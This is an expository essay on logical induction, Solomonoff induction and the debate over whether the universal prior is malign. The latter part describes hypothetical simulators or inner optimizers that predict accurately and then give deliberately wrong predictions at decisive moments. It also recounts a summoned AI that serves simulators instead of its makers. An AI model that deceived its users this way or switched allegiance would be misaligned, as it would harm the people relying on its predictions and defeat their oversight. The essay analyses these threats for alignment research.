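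Treating mathematics as data for M does not help either. Suppose we number the sentences of arithmetic, encode their truth values as bits and condition M on more axioms each day. M gives probability zero to the set of all complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The probability of the evidence shrinks toward zero as a result, and nothing ensures that the conditional probabilities stay sensible.

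### A slow function that defeats the obvious repair

The obvious fix is to run Solomonoff's method with a time limit. An essay in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents such a method as a failed attempt, included because its failure is surprising. The method draws programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, and limits how long each can take to output a bit. It keeps the programs whose outputs agree with every correct answer it has had time to compute.

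The goal is modest. If no fast program can predict a series of answers better than a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time, the method's probabilities should approach 1/3. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, constructed a case in which they do not. Let f be a function whose value f(n), 0 or 1, takes $2^n$ steps to compute and looks like a flip of that coin to any faster program. The bits to predict are

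$$E(2k) = f(2k), \qquad E(2k+1) = f(2k+1) \oplus f(10^k)$$

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. A program has $n^2$ steps to predict E(n).

Take k = 3, which links E(7) to E(1000).

1. A program has 49 steps for E(7), but f(7) takes 128. Both inputs to ⊕ look like coin flips, so the right probability of a 1 is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Suppose the program outputs a 1 with that probability.
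2. At E(1000) the program has a million steps and can easily compute f(7). It still cannot compute f(1000), so the right probability of a 1 is 1/3.
3. But if f(7) is 0, then E(7) and E(1000) are equal, and if f(7) is 1, they are opposite. A program that guesses E(1000) afresh may contradict its own guess for E(7), in which case one of the two must be wrong.
4. A program that copies or reverses its earlier guess, as f(7) requires, never contradicts itself. Its chance of getting both bits right is three times that of the program that guesses afresh if f(1000) is 1, and one and a half times if f(1000) is 0.

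Over many powers of ten, the copying program's advantage grows by a factor of about 1.9 per power, so after ten powers it is typically almost 600 times as likely to survive. The method therefore ends up copying, and its probability for a 1 at each power of ten switches between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settles at 1/3.

The problem comes from the order in which answers arrive. In ordinary sequence prediction, the predictor sees each bit before it predicts the next, so facts replace old guesses. Here E(7) remains unknown until someone computes f(1000). Until then, a poorly informed guess about E(7) influences a better-informed one about E(1000). A later essay in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* attributes the problem to "trying to stay consistent with its past dumber self". It proposes combining only probabilities computed with the same resources, but leaves open how well this would work.

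*Bounded Solomonoff Induction* then asked what the right analogue of Solomonoff induction is when computing time is limited. *Subsequence Induction (draft)* answered this for an easier setting, in which the predictor has time to work out all earlier answers before the next prediction. Its algorithm does nearly as well as any fast program on any quickly computable subsequence, even if the program makes no predictions elsewhere. Online learning researchers call this the sleeping experts setting, because an expert may "sleep" through questions it cannot answer. The slow function falls outside the easier setting, since E(7) is still unknown when the predictor reaches E(1000).

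### Sentences as shares

In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues found a solution that also works when answers arrive late. It uses traders that bet instead of programs that predict. Its definition has four parts.

1. Every sentence φ of a formal language has a share that is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the reasoner posts a price $P_n(\varphi)$ for each share and has to buy or sell any amount at that price. The price serves as the reasoner's probability for φ.
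2. A deductive process publishes a growing list of established sentences. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
3. A trader is a program that writes an order each day, in a time that grows at most polynomially with n. The order can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.
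4. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the list so far. A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, measured in every plausible world on every day, never falls below some fixed loss but has no upper limit.

A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day takes a limited risk until the proof appears, and then makes 50 cents a day without end, so these prices are not a logical inductor.

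Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents together cost five dollars. Once the theorem is on the list, the shares are worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world.

The classical argument for coherent probabilities requires a reasoner to avoid every set of bets that is sure to lose. Only a reasoner who knows all theorems can do this, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem the reasoner doesn't can always win. As Yuan explains, logical induction requires only that no efficient bookmaker can win unlimited amounts at limited risk.

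Even this weaker demand forces prices to reflect some facts long before they are proved. Imagine a very slow program that prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no single proof covers all inputs. For each n, there is a proof that the program prints one of these numbers on input n, but finding it may require running the program for a very long time. A trader that bought a share in each of these statements whenever its price was below 99 cents would eventually profit on every purchase. The price of the nth statement on day n must therefore approach one dollar as n grows, even though the program may finish much later. The prices of the three separate outcomes must also come to sum to one dollar, even while nobody can tell which will occur.

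Logical inductors also handle the slow function, provided that f looks random even to a program with the inductor's running time. If the prices of "E(1000) = 1" and its successors stayed at 4/9, a trader could sell those shares and gain an average of 1/9 of a dollar on each. This trader doesn't need to guess E(7) first, so it can't be penalized for an earlier wrong guess.

### How the algorithm sets prices

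The argument starts with a single trader whose orders the algorithm can read in advance. If the trader buys 10(0.6 − p) shares of φ at price p, where a negative number means a sale, the algorithm can post a price of 60 cents, at which the trader does not trade. For a trader with orders for many sentences, the more general argument uses a function that takes any list of prices, adds to each the number of shares the trader would buy, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This function is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world.

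Traders must respond continuously to prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy χ at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, no price would stop it from trading. A continuous trader has to shift gradually from buying to selling, and the price settles extremely close to 50 cents.

The exact fixed point may not be a rational number, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list at which the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than a dollar.

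The algorithm must also handle infinitely many traders at once. It runs through all efficient traders and gives each a series of budgets, scaling down any trade that might exceed the budget. It then merges them into one large trader, in which the kth trader with a budget of b dollars has weight $2^{-k-b}$. The merged trader's losses are limited because the weights shrink faster than the budgets grow. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, its fixed share of the merged trader would too. But the algorithm sets prices at which the merged trader gains less than a dollar, so no efficient trader exploits these prices.

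### Dominating an uncomputable prior

A logical inductor's price for any sentence converges to a limit, written $P_\infty$. To compare this limit with M, add symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ to the language, each either true or false, and let the axioms say nothing about them. Write $P_\infty(x)$ for the limiting price of the sentence that the first of these bits spell out the string x. Then there is a positive constant C such that, for every x,

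$$P_\infty(x) \ge C \cdot M(x)$$

The limit therefore dominates $M$. The dominance is strict, meaning that for every constant $c$ there is a string $x$ with $P_\infty(x) > c\,M(x)$.

The proof of the first part constructs a trader that relies on the fact that a program can approximate M from below. Suppose the inequality fails for every C. For each k, the trader sets aside $2^{-k}$ dollars to buy shares in strings whose price is below $4^{-k}$ times the current estimate of their probability under M. Because the inequality fails for every C, such strings appear for every k, and the trader eventually spends each of these amounts. On average under M, the shares bought with the kth amount pay at least $2^k$ dollars. They must pay at least the average on some sequence of bits, and the axioms never rule out any sequence. The trader risks at most a dollar in total but has a plausible net worth with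 no upper limit, which contradicts the definition of a logical inductor.

The proof of strictness uses a set of sequences that no program can produce. Given a numbering of all programs, a sequence belongs to the set if bit k is 0 whenever program k halts with output 0, and 1 whenever it halts with output 1. The other bits are free. If such a sequence were computable, a program could compute its own bit and output the opposite, violating the requirement on that bit.

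1. The requirements are consistent, and a program can list them one by one as it finds programs that halt. A logical inductor gives any such list a positive limiting probability of being true as a whole. Otherwise a trader could buy longer and longer portions of the list at prices that fall toward zero.
2. Suppose M also gave these sequences a positive weight, and call that weight one unit. Some finite collection of opening strings then covers all of them and has a total weight of at most 1.2 units.
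3. To find bit k, run programs until those whose output begins with one of these strings and reaches place k have a combined weight of 0.8. Choose the value of bit k that has more of this weight, which is at least 0.4.
4. If that value broke a requirement, at most 0.8 of the 1.2 units would remain for the sequences that meet them all, which have a weight of 1. The chosen value is therefore always allowed, and the procedure computes a sequence that cannot be computable.

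M therefore gives the set zero weight. Some of the set's members begin with strings to which $P_\infty$ gives vastly more probability than M does, even if neither gives any single infinite sequence in the set a positive probability.

A computable process can outdo the uncomputable prior M because the theorem concerns the limit of the process's prices, and only the prices on each day are computable. On any day the algorithm gives positive prices to only finitely many sentences, while M gives some weight to every string, so no day's prices dominate M. No program can approximate the limit from below, since M would then dominate it.

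No computable rule can tell how long to wait for a theorem's price to approach one dollar. Suppose a rule gave, for any sentence and any level below one dollar, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. To test a sentence, a program could search for a proof while also searching for a level that the price is below on some day after the one the rule gives. The price of an unprovable sentence converges to a value below one dollar, so one of the two searches would always end. The program would then decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

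The theorem connects M to the limiting prices, which do not themselves satisfy the logical induction criterion. A trader could exploit a market that posted these prices from the first day. Because the prices never change, the trader can extend a string by whichever bit is cheaper, and after 2k bits the string costs at most $4^{-k}$ dollars. Spending $2^{-k}$ dollars on it buys at least $2^k$ shares, and the trader exploits the market by doing this for every k.

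M's bound on prediction loss also holds for the limit, with at most $\log_2(1/C)$ bits added. If the axioms do not refute φ, the limiting price of φ is at least a constant times $2^{-K(\varphi)}$, so this lower bound is higher for simpler sentences.

A reasoner who must predict each bit before seeing it has no such guarantee. Putnam's argument, which Sterkenburg generalizes, still applies to the inductor's daily prices. The sequence that always goes against these prices is computable, so M learns to predict it, while the inductor never gives the correct bit better than even odds. No efficient trader can profit from this, because computing the exact price takes too long. The inductor dominates M only in the limit, and can do much worse than M when it has to predict each bit in advance.

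### The modified Demski prior

A strict dominance result of this kind already existed. Abram Demski proposed a prior over logical sentences in 2012, and *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* studied a modified version in August 2015. The modified prior draws random programs that list sentences, with shorter programs more likely, and discards any that lead to inconsistency. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* adds a symbol for the bits of an unknown sequence and compares the result with M.

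Its dominance proof uses one of the random programs instead of traders. This program simulates M's universal machine on coin flips and outputs sentences stating that the unknown bits match the machine's output. If the program takes c bits to describe, the prior gives every string at least about $2^{-c}$ times its probability under M.

To show strictness, the essay uses a hypothesis under which the bits record the truth value of every arithmetical sentence and so encode a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. The hypothesis has a finite description and thus a positive weight, but by a theorem of Antonín Kučera, no program with access to coin flips produces such an extension with positive probability. The later argument about logical inductors is essentially the same but uses a different set of uncomputable sequences.

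The essay defines dominance over all sets of sequences, while the later theorem about logical inductors compares only the probabilities of finite strings. A reader replied that the two definitions are equivalent for true probability distributions. But M is only a semimeasure, so whether the prior dominates it on every set depends on how one extends M from strings to sets, a problem the theorem avoids.

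Logical inductors therefore stand out for their behavior before the limit, not for strict dominance. The same essay conjectures that natural approximations of the modified Demski prior fail even when the predictor has time to compute all earlier answers. Programs can select which sentences to assert, and the method favors those that assert little because they are less likely to be thrown out. The essay also conjectures that updating on proofs by Bayes' rule would fix this.

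### Traders and sleeping experts

Bayesian mixtures and markets both belong to a tradition called prediction with expert advice, in which a forecaster combines many advisers and shifts weight toward the successful ones. In a Bayesian mixture, an expert's weight changes after a bit x according to

$$w_i' = w_i\,\frac{p_i(x)}{p(x)}$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the expert's probability for x and p(x) is the mixture's. The formula explains why Vovk's trick, the copying device in Kusum's proof, works: an expert that repeats the mixture's own probability keeps its weight unchanged. Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk used the trick to let an expert sleep inside a Bayesian mixture. A trader who sees the price and places no order achieves the same thing. In both cases, the specialist has to see the combined forecast before deciding whether to disagree with it.

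The method of setting prices also has a precedent in defensive forecasting, where the forecaster picks probabilities at which an imagined sceptic who bets against each forecast cannot gain capital. The logical induction algorithm does the same with its merged trader, but covers every sentence of a language and allows for proofs that arrive late.

The two theories differ more in how they protect specialists. Suppose every even bit is 1, the odd bits follow no computable pattern, and a Bayesian mixture includes an expert that predicts every odd bit correctly and with certainty, while its rivals give each odd bit even odds. Four odd bits raise this expert's weight 16-fold relative to the rivals. It can then give the next even bit a 90 percent chance of being 0, lose a factor of 10 when a 1 appears, and still have a net gain. By repeating this, the expert can make the mixture's forecasts of the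 even bits badly wrong infinitely often, even though those bits are always 1.

A logical inductor is safe from such an expert. A trader who knows only the rule for even bits would buy whenever the price of a 1 fell, and would make unlimited profits if this kept happening. Adding more traders cannot ruin the guarantee. For M, the class of hypotheses matters. Even Lattimore and colleagues' theorem about normalized M covers each bit only once all earlier bits are known. If a rule makes two future bits equal, a logical inductor learns to price them alike before either is known, but no comparable result exists for M.

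Solomonoff's method and Garrabrant's logical induction each have bounded and unbounded versions, so the common contrast between them as uncomputable and computable is mistaken. A time limit on programs makes Solomonoff's method computable, and removing the time limit on traders makes logical induction uncomputable. Unbounded logical induction is still not trivial. Even if some trader knew every theorem, the criterion would forbid only unlimited profits, so prices could still take time to reach their final values. The remaining difference is that Solomonoff's method weights experts by their whole record, while logical induction resists every profitable bet against the combined forecast.

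### Kosoy's standard

Logical induction lacks both the regret bounds and the realistic resource limits that Kosoy requires of a theory. A logical inductor would still be one if every price were set to zero on the 23rd day, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from one bad day. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about any particular finite period. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use, since it does a brute-force search through lists of prices and checks each one against every relevant assignment of truth values.

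Defenders can answer that logical induction is an ideal and should be compared with Solomonoff's theory, not with practical software. This is a fair reply to the complaint about speed but a weaker one to the demand for bounds, because Solomonoff's theory does bound M's total loss by the length of a rival's description. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable for logical inductors, because any inductor over a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic must take uncomputably long to recognize some theorems. Bounds for narrower classes of sentences remain possible, and finding them is an open problem.

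The limiting prices fail to satisfy the criterion, but the criterion may be too strict. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat and a collaborator studied a weaker criterion that accepts constant prices. They found that, perhaps under some technical assumptions, any single method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. If so, the choice between the two matters little for a general-purpose reasoner.

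Logical induction also does not define an agent, and its algorithm cannot prioritize a sentence that matters for a decision. Kosoy's 2017 work on incomplete models kept the market but applied it to observations. Kosoy's later physicalist theory returns to uncertainty about computations, but represents it with sets of distributions instead of market prices.

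## The argument that the universal prior is malign

In a Bayesian mixture, an expert that has gained weight through good predictions can then sway the mixture with a bad one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that in the Solomonoff prior M, some of these bad predictions would be deliberate. M gives weight to every program, including programs that simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings in those universes might want to influence people who rely on M. If such programs could gain enough weight to steer M's predictions, M would be a malign prior.

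The debate has taken place mostly in forum essays, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten of them from 2018 to 2025. The argument depends on comparing the lengths of programs that nobody has written, so supporters and critics both rely on rough estimates.

### Christiano's premises

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (Taylor, 2017) describes a typical use of such a predictor. People give it data from a sensor, ask what a person in a sealed room will type after thinking for a year, and act on the answer without waiting for the year to pass. Christiano's argument about such cases has four premises.

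1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. M has no penalty for running time, so these programs can run for as long as evolution takes.
2. Some of the inhabitants want to influence other universes and realize that M gives them a way to do it. If their physics is simple, programs that simulate their universe have substantial weight in M, and their behavior affects what those programs print.
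3. These inhabitants, the simulators, can find important uses of M elsewhere and work out what data the user has seen. They can then write out those data, followed by the continuation they prefer, in a place where a simple program would read them.
4. The program that prints this sequence is about as short as the honest program, which simulates the user's own universe and reads the real sensor, or is even shorter.

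If all four hold, M's prediction at an important moment depends largely on what the simulators want. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) points out that a single simple universe with interested inhabitants would be enough.

Xu estimates how many bytes it takes to specify such a universe, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. In a suitable programming language, the rules can be written in as few as 6 bytes. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads out one cell at intervals. The total is 16 bytes, and Xu gives a wider range of 10 to 1,000. Eight bytes can specify any pattern in an 8-by-8 square. This is the most doubtful part of the estimate, because nobody has shown that any of these patterns leads to intelligent life.

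### Bridge rules and their cost in bits

A theory of physics does not by itself predict what a camera will record. Every hypothesis in M is a program that prints the user's data, so it also needs a bridge rule, which translates a description of the universe into one agent's observations and actions. For a camera, the bridge rule has to identify the right planet and device, specify when to start, and convert something like the magnetization of a patch of a moving hard drive into bits.

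The bridge rule may account for most of the honest program's length. Charlie Steiner estimated in 2022 that a person receives about $10^{16}$ bits of sensory data in 80 years, while listing the states of all the electrons on Earth would take about $10^{51}$ bits. A program that described Earth directly would be far longer than the sensory data. The laws and starting conditions of the whole universe might fit into a few hundred bits, so the shortest honest program probably simulates the whole universe and then picks out one observer.

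Simulators can make their data much easier to find. In the Game of Life, they could change a single cell at regular intervals. Christiano suggests that in a universe more like ours, they could encode the data in the highest-energy events or in star-sized clumps of matter. They can use many such channels at once, since they don't need to know which one a given program reads.

The following figures are invented, but they show how the comparison works.

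| Part of the program | Honest program | Simulators' program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Rule for reading data from the universe | 1,000 bits | 850 bits |
| Choice among the simulators' targets | none | 50 bits |
| Total | 1,400 bits | 1,300 bits |

Saving 100 bits multiplies the prior odds by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Both programs print all the data seen so far, so the odds stay the same until their predictions differ. If no other programs matter, M then gives the simulators' continuation a probability of almost 1.

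The table allows the program 50 bits to select one of about a quadrillion places where the simulators can write different data streams. The simulators keep the number of bits down by ignoring uses of M that don't interest them. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of M that favors the simulators' universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest saves 30 to 40 bits, which the honest program in the table can't do. Participants in the debate call this focus on certain uses of M the anthropic update, because it takes into account what kind of observer is asking for a prediction.

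It is less clear whether simulators gain by running many copies. In a comment that Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wei Dai imagined a civilization that runs a trillion reconstructions of the user's planet, each with about the same weight as the real one. This is plausible if programs specify a planet by its coordinates, because each copy then takes about as many bits to specify as the original. But if a program specifies a kind of simulation and then numbers the matches, choosing one of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain from running so many.

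### Why the bound on prediction loss does not help

In this example, M's total loss can exceed the honest program's by at most about 1,400 bits. Suppose the honest program is always right, and the simulators' program agrees with it for a million predictions and then differs once. On that prediction, M gives the true outcome a probability of about $2^{-100}$ and loses about 100 bits, well within the bound. The simulators' program then drops out.

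The bound limits how often M can be badly wrong, but the simulators choose when those errors occur. In one of Xu's examples, people use M to decide what program to write and run next, and the simulators supply a program that brings the simulators into the users' universe. M would predict well afterwards, but its users might no longer be able to act on its predictions.

The simulators' program does not need extra code to switch from honest to dishonest predictions. It contains only physics, starting conditions and a reading rule, and its inhabitants decide for themselves to be accurate until an important moment arrives. The switch would make the program longer if the programmer had to write it in.

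Wyeth makes the better objection that a program needs extra bits to specify the one moment at which it intervenes, and few moments have short descriptions. A user who keeps seeing no intervention should eventually learn that such interventions don't happen. But the number of bits needed to specify a moment grows so slowly over time that simulators might still affect predictions for many years.

### Would anyone try?

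According to Wyeth, the simulators' universe would need simple laws and plenty of computing power. Life would also have to evolve there without the program specifying it, because a program that had to define intelligence could use the same definition to find the user in the real universe and leave out the simulators. The inhabitants would also have to care strongly about universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.

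Demski noted that life must also evolve early enough, because a very late starting time may take many bits to specify. Some enormous numbers have short descriptions, but the program has to start reading exactly where the data begin, and that time may not have one. The program could instead wait for a pattern so unlikely that only the simulators would produce it. The honest program also has to specify a starting time, so only the difference in the number of bits the two programs use for this matters.

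Simulators might prefer to use their computing power for something else. Xu replies that studying the users of M takes a roughly fixed amount of effort, which simulators can spread over a great many universes. Christiano adds that a civilization could make the attempt with a probability of only 1 percent, which would give its hypothesis a penalty of about 7 bits.

Simulators with opposite aims might also cancel out each other's influence. But weight falls exponentially with program length, so the simplest universe whose inhabitants have an interest in a decision may outweigh all the others. A hundred equally simple civilizations could also agree to each act with a probability of 1 percent, which gives each of them a hundredth of the influence on average.

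The objection from symmetry is that if everyone recognizes M as malign, nobody will use it, so nobody will have a reason to manipulate it. Xu accepts this reasoning but notes that it fails if a civilization with vast computing power starts relying on an approximation of M before anyone there thinks of the problem.

There is no direct evidence about what such beings would want. But with a 100-bit advantage, the two sides would be evenly matched even if only about one in $10^{30}$ of the relevant universes, weighted by their prior probability, made the attempt.

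### Can the simulators control the prediction?

The inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot observe how the program turns its internal state into output. If a machine has 80 instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, there are $3^{80}$ possible output rules, and the inhabitants cannot tell which is correct. On this view, a giant beacon is no more likely than a rock to affect the output. Christiano replies that nearly all these rules print incoherent output that soon fails to match the data. Among the rules that print something coherent, simulators can produce suitable output under many at once, while very few would print the data from a given camera.

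A more serious difficulty is that the simulators may be unnecessary. A program could search simulated universes for data streams that people use in important decisions and print one of them. It would benefit from the same anthropic update and print the stream's true continuation. This program has to define an important decision, while the simulators' program has to specify both a universe whose inhabitants come to understand the idea and a channel they can control. Christiano finds it implausible that the definition takes fewer bits to specify, but has no calculation to show this.

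The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected in 2024 that the argument is unclear about what the simulators simulate. M is uncomputable, so beings inside an ordinary program can neither compute it nor simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can simulate people who use a computable approximation. But anyone designing one for practical use would penalize slow programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is extremely slow. The simulators could then influence only M, which they could not reason about.

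Self-reference is also a problem. If the user's predictor runs the simulators' program, an exact simulation of the user contains a slower copy of the simulators. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when their program's output matters, the simulators have already passed that moment in their own history.

A commenter replied that influence doesn't require an exact simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will decide whom to trust without cloning the government and the other nine experts. In response, nostalgebraist compared this approximation to ignoring the thin layer of slow air around an aircraft wing, which leads to badly wrong predictions of the forces on the wing. A small error in a self-referential problem may likewise change the whole answer.

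Steiner's version avoids part of the difficulty. In it, people live in a computable universe until they find an oracle for M. The simulators can run that universe up to the first question, record the data and write down the continuation they want. If they cannot predict the oracle's answer, they can prepare for every possible answer, which takes one extra bit of program for each bit of output. The honest program needs the same extra bits because it cannot predict the answers either. So uncomputability does not rule out manipulation of the exact prior, but nostalgebraist's objection remains strong against any inference from M to a practical predictor.

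### How many people use the prior

Steiner began as a sceptic, estimated the program lengths and concluded that M is malign but that this is "not a big deal". The result depends on how many people consult M. The honest program has to pick out one observer among all similar observers in the universe, while the simulators have to pick out one user of M. If only one person ever uses M, identifying that person takes hardly more bits than identifying the universe, and the simulators have a large advantage. That advantage disappears if everyone uses M, because picking out one user then takes as many bits as picking out one observer. The first person to find an oracle and use it for a momentous decision would therefore be in the most danger.

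Steiner calls the problem a curiosity because nobody has such an oracle. Practical systems, such as neural networks, give no weight to universes they can't simulate. Steiner accepts that a trained network might contain an optimizer with its own aims, but thinks it would arise because pursuing goals is a good way to solve problems. The argument about M, by contrast, depends on enough computing power to simulate entire universes.

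### Why Wyeth partly changed position

Wyeth used to think that reasoning with M is correct, so that if M assigns weight to simulators, its users should too, and the simulators' influence is not an attack. Conversations with Demski, Kosoy, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat partly changed Wyeth's mind in 2025.

Wyeth now thinks M is wrong about its own place in the world. M's weights do not favor hypotheses in which an agent or a computer receives the data over ones in which the data comes from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that the sensor is on a robot or a brain. A person would not count these bits against a theory, because anything that reasons about our universe is already part of it.

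Simulators avoid most of the bits needed to find the predictor because they care only about decision makers. In a universe full of intelligent life, "intelligence" also takes few bits to describe. The question is whether describing the physics of that universe takes more bits than the honest program uses to find the predictor. Wyeth doesn't know, but thinks it can't take many more. For comparison, Wyeth imagines someone who finds it so unlikely that they are a thinking being rather than a rock that they conclude a God must have made them and may punish them.

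Wyeth still guesses that M is probably not malign in practice. The argument works only if every condition on the simulators holds, and it may not apply to the approximation of M that any robot we could build would use.

### Simulations without Solomonoff

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without program lengths. In its example, humanity asks an honest oracle whether its president will be more satisfied in ten years if humanity goes to war with an alien civilization or if it gives in to the aliens' demands. The oracle reasons that simulated decisions of this kind probably outnumber real ones, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens'. Such simulators would show the president approving of surrender. The oracle therefore predicts that surrender will satisfy the president more, even though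 humanity would almost certainly win a real war.

The Solomonoff version weights simulations by description length instead of counting them, so even one simulation can have great weight if it runs at an easily described place in a simple universe. Matolcsi is right that the arguments have the same structure, and replacing M with another predictor would not by itself prevent the failure. But their weaknesses differ, because the version with M depends on a comparison of program lengths, while the version without M needs a way to count simulated and real observers in an infinite universe.

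Matolcsi thinks the people's main mistake was to ask for a probability when they cared about expected value. Suppose a simulation is 999 times as likely as reality, but a decision made in reality affects a million times as much. The real case then matters about a thousand times more, so people should act as if they are in it. Kosoy argued similarly, in a comment on Taylor's essay, that a copy of a person on a simulated Earth has good reason to suspect a simulation but should still act as the original would.

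This does not solve the problem. If the simulators' hypothesis is $2^{100}$ times as likely, the stakes in reality have to be more than $10^{30}$ times as large to outweigh it. Weighing the stakes also requires the right values, and an AI that learns its values by predicting what a person would do can learn the wrong ones if simulators control those predictions. Kosoy therefore divides the task into giving the honest hypothesis a weight comparable to the malign ones and then making the AI act cautiously where the remaining hypotheses disagree.

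### Which premises survive limited computation

| Premise | Exact prior M | Simplicity prior with limited computation |
|---|---|---|
| Short programs contain agents | Plausible, because running time is free | Full simulations are usually too slow, but a program may reason about such agents |
| The agents want to influence users | Needs someone who uses an uncomputable predictor | Needs only users of a powerful ordinary predictor |
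| They can reproduce a user's data | Has to work around the uncomputability of M | Easier in principle, if they have far more computing power than the user |
| Their program is at least as short as the honest one | Depends on the cost of bridge rules | Also depends on how well each hypothesis can be approximated |

Only the free running time in the first row needs the exact prior. In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argues that the danger applies to any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses about its own observations, and can estimate which civilizations would run simulations and what they would want. Kosoy illustrates this with a being that wizards summon to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics, and assuming that simulators exist would not explain the physics any better. But it would explain why the being is at the center of the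 wizards' circle instead of being a milkmaid or some water in the sea. The being concludes that simulators created it and serves them instead of the wizards.

A time limit on programs only partly answers the argument. One commenter on Wyeth's essay prefers a predictor that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, because a loss bound still holds relative to every program within those limits. Another replied that such limits exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, since simulating it takes far too long. The predictor would have to rely on whichever fast programs work, and one of them might be an efficient predictor with aims of its own. The loss bound does not rule this out, since such a program could save its wrong predictions for when they would best serve its aims.

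Kosoy concedes that a formal analysis is missing and would need a theory that doesn't assume realizability. The argument for bounded predictors is therefore less developed than the argument for M. It also depends on the AI reasoning well enough to draw conclusions about simulators, an ability the exact prior has automatically because it runs every program.

### Proposed repairs

A speed prior penalizes running time, typically by one bit for each doubling, so a simulation that takes $10^{60}$ steps is penalized by about 200 bits. But a benign program that simulates the whole universe gets a similar penalty, so the competition is then between faster approximations. Taylor expects the speed prior to fail because a short, fast program could reason abstractly about how likely it is that aliens control the data, without simulating them. A commenter doubted this, asking how such a program could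 know what the aliens would write without simulating them. Evan Hubinger adds that the fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for another program and run it. The program found this way need not be especially fast, and it could have aims of its own.

Randomizing the choice of universal machine would make it harder for simulators to target users whose machine favors the simulators. People could base the choice on precise historical data that take a lot of computation to simulate. Xu estimates that this targeting gives simulators an advantage of 20 to 30 bits, so removing it would not overcome a 100-bit advantage from reading rules that take fewer bits to specify. Simulators who can reproduce the history exactly would lose none of their advantage.

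Another repair is to build the anthropic update into the predictor, so that it assumes it is a physical device in some universe. Taylor shows how aliens could exploit this assumption by building many such devices and feeding them the same data, followed by a message of the aliens' choice. They could even use real planets instead of simulations, with tiny robots that alter what the person in the sealed room types. Most devices that had received that data would then be in these "zoos". Giving more weight to devices whose decisions affect more of the universe would help only if the designers knew which parts of the universe matter. Otherwise the aliens could build their zoos near regions that the designers had overvalued.

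Kosoy suggested in reply that hypotheses should be able to refer to the predictor's own source code in a few bits. A rule such as "find the place where this code is running" would then be short, and the honest program would no longer need a long description of the device. Designers could provide models of physics in the same way.

An AI could also stop and ask a human whenever its motives or hypotheses conflict. Kosoy objects that if every slight conflict counts, the AI will always be waiting for an answer. If it ignores hypotheses with much less weight than the leading one, it may ignore the honest one. Keeping every hypothesis whose weight is within some factor of the leading one's avoids this if the factor is large enough, but the resources the method needs to run may grow in proportion to that factor. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that the factor would have to be $2^{100}$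 or more, which would make the method useless.

Kosoy later proposed a prior that combines simplicity with ease of computation. It generates a hypothesis in four steps.

1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior to serve as the physics.
2. Draw a whole number n from a distribution that often gives very large values.
3. Draw a random finite automaton with n states. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which state it is in.
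4. Feed the program's output to the automaton, which serves as the bridge rule.

Under the new prior, physics still has to be simple but may be slow to compute, and the bridge rule may be complicated as long as it is easy to compute. Because every hypothesis is allowed a long bridge rule, simulators gain little by shortening theirs. The new prior differs from M by at most a constant factor, as two versions of M do, but this doesn't count against the proposal because the advantage it has to remove is also a constant factor.

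Christiano worried that the physics could be a program that runs all possible programs, and that the automaton could then select the output of one of them without any penalty. Kosoy replied that this selection would be very improbable. If selecting a 100-bit program takes about 100 particular states in an automaton with a million states, the chance that a random automaton contains them is around $10^{-600}$, far smaller than the program's weight in M, which is about $2^{-100}$, or $10^{-30}$.

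Kosoy hoped to prove that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar beliefs under this prior, but offered only a sketch. Christiano remained concerned that simulators could exploit any other error in the prior, such as a poor choice of programming language or a missing anthropic update. Kosoy expects most such errors to be harmless, because simulators in the universes an error favors will tend to make the same error and so choose the wrong targets. Kosoy's physicalist theory goes further and removes the observer's viewpoint from the hypotheses, so they no longer need bridge rules.

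## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the agent's place in the universe

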